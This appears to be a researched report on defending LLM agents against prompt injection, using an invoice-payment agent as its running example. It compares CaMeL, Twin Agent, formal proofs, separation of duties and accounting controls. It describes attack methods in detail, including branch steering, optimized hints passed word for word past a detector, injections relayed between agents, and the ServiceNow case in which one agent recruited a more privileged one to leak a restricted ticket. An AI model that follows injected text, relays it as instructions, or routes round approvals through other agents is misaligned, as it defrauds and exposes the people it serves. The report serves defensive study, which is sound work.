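*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) ran CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports running CaMeL's released code, adapted to fit the benchmark. Nikolaou and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 and ran only the ordinary tasks, without attacks.

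| Rerun | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 30.9% | 0% |
| *SecureClaw* | 29.9% (29 of 97) | 0% (0 of 629) |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | 50.5% (49 of 97) | Not tested |

Without a defense, Hu and colleagues' agent completed 61.9% of the tasks, and 41.5% of the attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, it completed 30.9% of the tasks, half as many. The original CaMeL paper reported roughly 35%, and Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to allowing the privileged model three attempts at a plan instead of ten, which they did to save computing. *SecureClaw* and *Twin Agent* both present rival defenses, so their researchers had less reason to tune CaMeL carefully.

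CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because its policies block legitimate tool calls. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning the policies on halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL, it completed only 6 of the 16 banking tasks.

Planning in advance also reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* by turning all policies off. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates work to four specialists, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and adjust, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write code to parse the output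 before seeing any of it. The researchers therefore had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance.

A better planner should therefore recover some of the lost work, but not the calls that policies block.

The security gain also depends on the model. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% with GPT-4.1. With GPT-5.5, none of these fixed attacks succeeded even without CaMeL.

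### The guarantee can stop at the next agent

Peters-Gill and colleagues also showed that several agents can be insecure together even if CaMeL protects each one. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. The coordinator got the details from a database agent, then passed a summary to a notification agent. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents treated it as data, but the coordinator included it in its message to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated the whole message as a request from its user. The notification agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outsider.

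An invoice reader that writes to a payment agent in ordinary sentences could fail in the same way. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by splitting each message between agents into an instruction and a set of data values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data never reaches the receiving agent's privileged model. After this change, no attack on their benchmark succeeded, but completed work on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points on average.

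### What separation guarantees

Dongol (2026) analyzes this kind of separation mathematically in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. Claude Code helped write the proofs, and the proof checker Isabelle/HOL verified them all.

The analysis compares two agents that run the same fixed plan, each under a monitor, which is software that allows or denies every call. In the reference agent, the quarantined model answers every question honestly. In the other, the attacker chooses the answers, which may depend on any private data in the question. The planner never sees untrusted content and the quarantined model has no tools, so an injection can't add a call to the plan. It can only supply wrong answers, which the plan then uses.

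This follows from how Dongol defines the agents, so it applies to a real system only if the system matches the definitions. For an invoice agent, the most important conditions are:

- A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted content. If the clerk pastes a vendor's email into the request, the planner has read untrusted content.
- A trusted interpreter runs the plan, so no model can skip or change a step.
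- Every tool call and every read of outside content goes through the monitor.
- The attacker can't write to any source that the plan treats as trusted. Vendor records fail this condition if an email can change them.

Dongol's proofs concern leaks of private data. Call the secrets that a run t reads Sec(t), the attacker's inputs Act(t), and what the attacker observes Obs(t). Two runs t₁ and t₂ leak the difference between secrets σ₁ and σ₂ if

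Sec(t₁) = σ₁, Sec(t₂) = σ₂, Act(t₁) = Act(t₂) and Obs(t₁) ≠ Obs(t₂).

The attacker did the same thing both times and saw something different because the secrets differed. An agent is relatively secure if, whenever two of its runs leak such a difference, the reference agent also has two runs that leak it, starting from the same memory and trusted inputs as the agent's two runs but possibly with different inputs from the attacker. Suppose a user wants an assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that obtains the calendar doesn't violate relative security, because the attacker could have obtained it by requesting a meeting.

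By this standard, separating the models isn't enough to protect private data. In one example, the plan gives the quarantined model the user's private notes and an attacker's email, asks it to write a reply, and sends that reply to the attacker. An injection in the email can make the model quote the notes in the reply. Tags like CaMeL's prevent this however the quarantined model behaves, because the monitor refuses to send anything computed from the notes. The monitor also refuses to send an honest reply, because the model computed it from the same notes. And if the attacker can see the contents of refused requests, the notes can still leak.

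Dongol's analysis also includes an agent with no separation, which needs the user's approval for each reply. If an approval covers any single use of the sending tool, an injected request can use it first to send private data. If it covers the exact reply, only approved replies go out, and legitimate replies still arrive. The proof assumes that the model doesn't obey injections forever and that the attacker learns nothing from timing. Likewise, an accounts department would do better to approve a payment of $12,000 to a specific account than to approve any one payment.

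One of Dongol's examples also repeats Spera's result for leaks. In it, an email summarizer is secure if it has only the inbox or only a tool for fetching web pages, but not if it has both.

### When the plan branches on an untrusted answer

In another of Dongol's examples, the plan queries the quarantined model and sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Neither number is private, so both pass the tag check. But an injection can make the answer depend on the user's notes, so the number reveals something about them. CaMeL's designers meant to close this gap with a strict mode that also tags values with the conditions that led to them, but Dongol did not model it.

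Garby and colleagues describe a related gap in how CaMeL tracks private data. Suppose a variable starts as "yes", and the plan changes it to "no" only if a confidential balance is low. When the balance is high, the plan never touches the variable, so the interpreter never tags it as confidential. If the plan then sends a message only when the variable is still "yes", the message reveals that the balance is high. An attacker can't write CaMeL's plans, so this matters only if an honest plan happens to work this way. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and used a proof checker to prove its tracking sound. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs that were attacked.

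Dongol leaves out attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything, so the proofs don't cover fraudulent payments. Branches matter for payments too. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that under CaMeL, untrusted data can determine which branch of a plan runs but can't add a new one, and they call an attack that exploits this "branch steering".

Suppose a plan for invoices includes the line "if the vendor has changed banks, replace the account on file". An email can then change the bank details by getting the quarantined model to answer "yes", without adding any call to the plan. Similarly, if a plan loops through the mailbox and pays every matching invoice, each new email that matches will repeat the payment step. But if the plan has no line that changes bank details, no email can make the agent change them.

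### Work that no one can plan in advance

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), which includes both the Dual LLM pattern and planning in advance, accepts that making an agent secure will remove some of its abilities. It argues that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so developers should restrict what each agent can do.

The restriction is most limiting when the right next step depends on what the agent has just read. An invoice may cover two purchase orders, subtract a credit, or be a reminder for a bill the company has already paid. A clerk would read it and then decide what to look up, but a fixed plan can handle only the cases its planner foresaw. The company can ask for plans with more branches, but each branch that contains a privileged action is another way a stranger's email might trigger one.

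Hu and colleagues tested an extreme form of separation on software repair. The model that could change the code received nothing from the model that read the bug report. It completed none of the tasks, whereas an ordinary agent completed 61.2%. The model changing the code needs at least some information from the report, since it can't fix a bug without a description of it.

Planning is also harder when an agent works by clicking through a program's screens, as it might with old accounting software. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for AgentDojo's tasks average only 4.9 tool calls, because the planner can list most of what might happen. With screens, the planner can't predict what will appear, and errors can accumulate after one unexpected result because the plan has no branch for recovering.

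Extra models and repeated attempts also add expense and delay. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a system that used a strong model for planning and a small, locally run model to look at the screen. Planning and annotation used an average of 73,000 tokens per task, and the small model used 258,000. The expensive model therefore handled less than a quarter of the tokens, but the system could make up to five attempts at each task.

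Dividing the work can save money, because reading a total off an invoice is easier than writing a plan. As Willison notes, a company could run a small quarantined model on its own computers and use an outside provider only for planning. The provider would then see the clerk's request but none of the vendors' emails.

### Short hints instead of a fixed plan

Twin Agent, the system that Hu and colleagues published in July 2026, tries to keep the separation without fixing a plan. One model, the Explore Agent, reads untrusted content but can't take privileged actions. The other, the Safe Agent, has the privileged tools but never sees the raw content. They work together one step at a time:

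1. The Explore Agent reads the untrusted content and everything the Safe Agent has done so far.
2. It writes a short hint about what to do next. The limit was 100 characters in most tests and 200 on AgentDojo.
3. Software cuts off or blocks a hint that is too long. A detector, which is also a language model, blocks any hint that looks like an injection.
4. The Safe Agent reads the hint, chooses an action, and the cycle repeats.

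Because the Explore Agent can see the Safe Agent's progress, it only has to supply the fact needed for the next step, rather than a summary of the whole document. For example, if an invoice had an unexpected credit, the Explore Agent could point it out when the Safe Agent was about to pay the full amount.

But a hint is free text, so the design breaks Willison's rule. Hu and colleagues instead assume that an attacker will rarely find an injection that is short enough to fit in a hint, gets past the detector and persuades a strong model.

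Twin Agent was tested on 232 software repair tasks with prompt injections in the bug reports, on AgentDojo, and on 60 customer-management and finance tasks from DecodingTrust-Agent. Each row compares Twin Agent with an ordinary agent that reads and acts in one context.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks completed, ordinary agent | Tasks completed, Twin Agent | Attacks succeeded, ordinary agent | Attacks succeeded, Twin Agent |
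|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

Twin Agent completed twice as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL in the same study, but its results varied by type of task. The share of workplace chat tasks it completed fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. The share of banking tasks rose from 43.8% to 56.2%, a difference of only two tasks out of 16.

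The attacks in the table were static, but Hu and colleagues also built one specifically for Twin Agent, using an automated attacker that revised each hint up to 100 times. They then planted text in the bug report to make the Explore Agent pass the hint on word for word. It did so every time, which confirms Willison's warning about what a quarantined model's free text can carry. In full runs on the 232 tasks, malicious hints got past the detector in 57, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 (4.7% of all tasks).

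None of those 11 attacks succeeded when the researchers ran each one five more times. They conclude that success was partly a matter of chance, so an attacker who sends a company the same email repeatedly could still succeed. The researchers optimized the hints against a single step because optimizing them over a whole task would have cost too much, and a better-funded attacker might do better.

The limit on hint length lets a developer trade security for usefulness. Hu and colleagues tried limits from 50 to 200 characters, and no limit. The agent completed more tasks with longer hints, but more attacks also succeeded. The researchers used only 20 tasks and ten attack attempts for each limit, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. At 50 and 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent.

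Hu and colleagues acknowledge that Twin Agent has no formal guarantee. Any hint might lead the Safe Agent to use any tool it has, whereas CaMeL's interpreter prevents an email from adding a tool call, whatever the email says.

A length limit is also less effective against lies than against instructions. An international bank account number has at most 34 characters, so a 100-character hint has room for a false one. A hint of that length in ordinary keyboard characters can carry up to about 657 bits of information, compared with 5.3 bits for a choice among 40 purchase orders.

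## What can still go wrong once they are separated?

A model that never sees a vendor's email can still make a wrong payment, because some of the values it uses come from that email. In the Dual LLM pattern, the controller checks that a bank account number has the right length, but a criminal's account number also passes that check. The criminal doesn't need to take over the quarantined model, since a model that works correctly will copy a false account number from a forged invoice.

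To check whether a value is true, the company has to compare it with something the sender couldn't write, such as the company's own purchase order. A false value does much more harm in some fields than in others, so the company can accept values from the email for some fields and not for the rest.

### What a false value can cost

Each row of the table assumes a $12,000 order and a false value that gets past the check.

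| Field | May the email supply it? | What to check it against | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Yes, to find the vendor's record | Vendor records and open purchase orders | $12,000, paid to the wrong vendor on file |
| Invoice number | Yes | Earlier invoices from that vendor | $12,000, paid a second time |
| Amount | Yes, up to the order plus a tolerance | Purchase order and delivery record | $240 with a 2% tolerance |
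| Due date | Yes, within the agreed terms | Payment terms in the order | A late fee, a lost discount or some interest |
| Bank account | No | Account on file, which only a person can change | $12,000, plus later payments if the false account stays on file |

A false vendor name does limited damage if the payment software takes the bank account from the vendor's record. The money then goes to another real vendor, and the company has to ask for it back.

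The invoice number has to come from the vendor, and companies use it to catch duplicates. According to the Washington State Auditor's Office's *Accounts Payable Guide* (2021), most accounting programs raise an exception when someone enters the same invoice number and date twice for one vendor. But the Controllers Council, an association for people who oversee company accounts, describes criminals who resubmit real invoices with a new number, a new date or a different bank account. The Washington guide also describes a check that doesn't depend on the invoice number. A purchase order closes once the vendor has billed for everything the company received, so another invoice against it stands out.

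The company can decide how much it is willing to lose to overcharging. The guide notes that a policy might allow a small variance between invoice and order. With a 2% tolerance, a vendor could overcharge by up to $240 on a $12,000 order without anyone checking. A tolerance of zero would prevent that loss, but an employee would have to examine every invoice that was a few dollars off.

A tolerance makes no sense for a bank account number, because a single wrong digit makes it a different account. If the agent accepts the account number from the email, the company can lose the whole $12,000, which is 50 times the loss from a wrong amount. If the agent also saves that number on the vendor's record, later payments go to the criminal too, until somebody notices.

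The due date matters least. Paying $12,000 a month early costs about $49 at 5% annual interest, and missing a 1% discount costs $120. A false date does more harm if it makes staff hurry. The guide warns that rush payments bypass the normal process and make duplicates more likely, and it says staff should be free to hold any payment that looks strange. An agent should have no faster route that skips checks when an invoice is marked urgent.

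Large organizations already pay invoices without taking bank details from them. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Payment by Electronic Funds Transfer-System for Award Management* (2018), a standard contract clause, the US government pays contractors at the account listed in its own register. Contractors that change banks have to update the register. If the details are wrong, the government may withhold payment until the contractor corrects them. If the money has already gone to the wrong account because the contractor's details were wrong or had changed within the previous 30 days, the government is treated as having paid, and the contractor has to recover the money. So if a criminal manages to change a contractor's entry, the clause protects the government better than the contractor.

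### Controls that accountants already use

The hypothetical invoice agent compares an invoice with a purchase order. Accountants also compare them with a delivery record, a check they call a three-way match. The Washington guide recommends paying only if the quantities and prices in all three documents agree, and advises against skipping this check to save time.

The hypothetical agent has no tool for reading delivery records, so it would pay a known vendor for goods that never arrived, as long as the invoice matched an open order. US federal rules don't allow this. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Payment documentation and process* (2026) requires a receiving report or another official authorization to support almost every invoice payment. The responsible official, not the vendor, signs the report, which gives the quantities the government accepted and the date, and the vendor writes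 no part of it.

Under the guide, an authorized person approves the invoice when there is no purchase order to check it against. An agent would have to wait for that approval too.

Another control is separation of duties, which means no single person can carry out a transaction from start to finish. The guide divides the work into authorizing payments, recording them, handling the money or goods, and reconciling the bank account. Ideally, nobody does more than one of these. In a stricter version, accounts payable clerks also may not add vendors or edit vendor records.

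The invented agent breaks that rule because it can both change a vendor's bank details and queue a payment. A company that followed the stricter version wouldn't give both powers to a human clerk either, because together they make fraud possible even without prompt injection. The Washington State Auditor's Office, in *Are your ACH internal controls strong enough to protect you from fraudsters?* (2022), points out that an employee with the right access can put a personal account on a vendor's record with a few keystrokes. Some switch back and forth between the vendor's account and their own to avoid detection.

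Separating reading from paying doesn't satisfy the accounting rule by itself. The Dual LLM pattern gives every tool to the privileged model, so that model could still change bank details and then make a payment to the new account. A company would also have to take the bank details tool away from that model and leave such changes to a person who doesn't make payments.

### Confirming new bank details by telephone

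That person must then check whether a request to change bank details is real. According to the League of Minnesota Cities' *Don't fall prey to Electronic Funds Transfer (EFT) fraud*, the most important rule is to call the requester using contact information the organization already has and ignore any number in the request.

The rule of calling the number on file fails if a criminal has already changed that number. *How to prevent ACH and bank fraud* (Washington State Auditor's Office, 2020) describes a case at a large government agency. Criminals had taken over a vendor's mailbox and asked the agency to update the vendor's contact information. The agency checked by writing to the vendor's known email address, where the criminals confirmed the change. When they later asked to change the vendor's bank details, the agency followed its rule and called the number on file, which the criminals answered.

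The phone number on a vendor's record therefore needs as much protection as the bank details. The auditor recommends a second form of approval for any contact change requested by email, and a log of such changes. Before changing bank details, staff should check the log and, if the vendor's contact information changed recently, confirm the request in several other ways. The log shows where a phone number came from, which many vendor records omit. Staff may need to look back several months, because criminals can wait that long between requesting the contact change and requesting the bank change, according to the auditor's 2022 article.

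Richardson (2026), in *AP Fraud Bootcamp*, a training course for accounts payable staff, warns that the confirmation call is not a "silver bullet". Criminals may have tricked the vendor into revealing the answers beforehand, or staff may skip the call because the request arrives in a real email thread. Richardson also mentions websites with fraudulent contact information, so the auditor's suggestion to look up a vendor's number on its website is safe only if the company already knows the website is the vendor's.

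Banks also offer services that check who owns an account, and the Washington guide recommends asking about them. Richardson warns that these checks aren't enough either, because a criminal can open an account using the vendor's details.

None of these checks is complete, but combining them helps because they fail in different circumstances. A criminal who controls a vendor's mailbox can answer any email the company sends. To pass a phone check as well, the criminal must have changed the number on file or learned the right answers. An agent that "verifies" a change by replying to the vendor's email adds almost no protection, because the answer comes from the same mailbox that may be compromised.

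Checking first matters because the company may not get its money back. Washington's governments reported losing $4.7 million in 2020 and 2021 to criminals who diverted payments to employees and vendors. According to the auditor, the receiving bank doesn't have to return a diverted payment, and the money may already be gone.

### The Arup fraud

People also accept false values. In business email compromise, criminals impersonate an executive or supplier, or take over a real mailbox. This fraud cost $3 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

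In one of the best-known frauds of this kind, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about HK$200 million (US$25 million) in January 2024. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator that doesn't name the company, gives the police account. The employee received an email from someone posing as the chief financial officer in the UK, who invited him to a group video meeting about confidential transactions. The criminals had made the video in advance from public recordings of the officer, so no real conversation took place. They ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the payment instructions by instant message.

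Police told AFP that everyone else in the meeting was fake and that the money left in 15 transfers to five local bank accounts (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). Fortune (2024), which identifies the company as Arup, reports that the employee was suspicious at first but discovered the fraud only when he checked with the company afterwards.

In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, says that the criminals compromised none of the company's systems. He calls the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering". Arup's payment systems carried out an authorized employee's instructions, as the invoice agent's payment software would.

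The employee had an email, a meeting and a series of messages that all agreed, but the criminals had produced all three. A call to the finance chief on a number Arup already had would have supplied independent evidence. The employee's later check did supply it, and might have saved most of the money if it had come even just after the first transfer. A rule that payments go only to accounts on file would probably also have stopped the transfers, unless the five accounts were already there. A second approver who had not been in the meeting might have stopped them too.

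No AI agent took part in the payments, but the case shows that having a person approve payments doesn't help if everything that person sees comes from the criminal. A clerk who approves a payment based on an agent's summary is in a similar position, because the email can make the summary false, as it did in Forcepoint's test.

### Separation of duties in software

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, applies the accounting principle to agents that run commands and change files. The system has four roles:

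1. A planner, which is the agent, proposes an action.
2. A policy gate, which is ordinary software with 17 rules, allows the action, refuses it or asks a person.
3. An executor checks the approval again and runs the action.
4. An auditor regularly reviews a record of everything the other three did.

The agent can't edit the gate, its rules or the record. An approval covers only the exact content the gate checked, and it can be used only once.

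Jing tested the system on 313 cases, of which 54 were legitimate tasks. The rest included openly dangerous commands, disguised ones, attempts to alter an action after approval, and deliberate faults such as a missing rules file. Every case starts after an agent has proposed an action, so any injection is treated as having already worked, and the benchmark measures only whether the system stops the resulting action.

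The main results cover 117 disguised commands that could really have run. The last setup adds a sandbox, in which the operating system limits which files a command can change.

| Setup | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's commands run directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that checks the text of each command | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
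| All four roles and the sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Almost a third of the attacks still worked after the roles were divided, and the sandbox stopped three-quarters of those. The sandbox also caused all six refusals among the 54 legitimate tasks. These tasks passed the gate and then failed because the sandbox protected some folders that the gate allowed them to change. Jing concludes that the gate and the sandbox should use the same boundaries. With only 54 tasks, the true refusal rate could be from 5% to 22%.

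The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran 94 of the disguised attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable test, 5 had an effect, or 7.6%. The similar rates are less reassuring than they look, because the simulation had predicted only 3.0% for those same 66 attacks. It had predicted five successes across all 94, but none of them were among the five attacks that actually had an effect.

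Jing also tried instructing three models to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. In a smaller sample, between 90% and 100% of the disguised attacks succeeded. But Jing counted a request for confirmation as a successful attack, assuming that an agent might approve its own request. The models would have done better if a careful person had answered those requests.

The rule about exact content is the most useful part for payments. An earlier version let an agent get approval for one action and then substitute another. Binding the approval to the content and checking it again before execution raised the share of tampering attempts blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. An approval to "pay this vendor $12,000" has the same weakness if someone can change the vendor's bank account before the payment goes out. The approval should include the account number, and the payment software should block the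 payment if the number has changed. In the manual version of this check used by accounts departments, the Washington guide has supervisors compare the payments they approved with those actually made.

Jing did not test payments, and such a gate would have difficulty recognizing a false invoice. A command that deletes a protected file is dangerous whoever asks for it, but whether a $12,000 payment is right depends on what the company ordered and received. The gate would have to check the invoice against the purchase order, the delivery record and the account on file, which amounts to a three-way match.

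### Agents that can call one another

Jing does not cover agents that collude against the controls, but quotes an industry analysis of the problem. Separation of duties works among people because nobody can approve their own request, but agents can approve theirs "by routing through each other". This can happen without collusion if one agent passes on a request that it should have treated as data.

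In November 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security for business software, published an example from Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI system for handling companies' internal requests. He created a user who could file support tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and placed an injection in one of that user's tickets. An administrator then asked an agent to categorize the ticket. That agent's own job was harmless, but it brought in a more powerful agent that could read and edit records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's ticket, where the user could read them.

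ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email the contents of records to an outsider.

Two default settings made this possible. ServiceNow put agents that shared a chat channel on the same team and let them find one another, often without the customer realizing it. The agents also ran with the rights of whoever started the task, here an administrator, even though the text steering them came from a user with very few rights. Under David C's rule, the agents would have had only that user's rights and couldn't have read the restricted ticket.

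AppOmni reports that ServiceNow's security team called the behavior intended and clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the default configuration was the cause, rather than a bug in the AI. The AI Agent Index, a catalog of agent products, lists the finding as research into a risk, not an incident.

A carefully separated invoice system has the same weakness if its platform lets the reading agent ask the paying agent for help, as in the two-agent case Surapani and colleagues described. Adding a third agent to approve payments may not help much if it relies on the reading agent's account of the invoice. An approver that runs on the same model may also be misled by the same text.

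AppOmni recommends splitting agents into separate teams, each with only the agents that one task needs, and requiring a person's approval before any agent edits records or sends email. It also sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behavior. Separating the teams limits the damage from an injection but doesn't prevent it, since an attacker can still misuse whatever the agents on one team can do.

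A company can't isolate the two agents completely, because the paying agent has to learn about new invoices. Even if the reading agent can send only a form, as in the Dual LLM pattern, the payment software should check that form as strictly as it would check a stranger's invoice. It should also take the bank account from the company's records, whichever agent makes the request.
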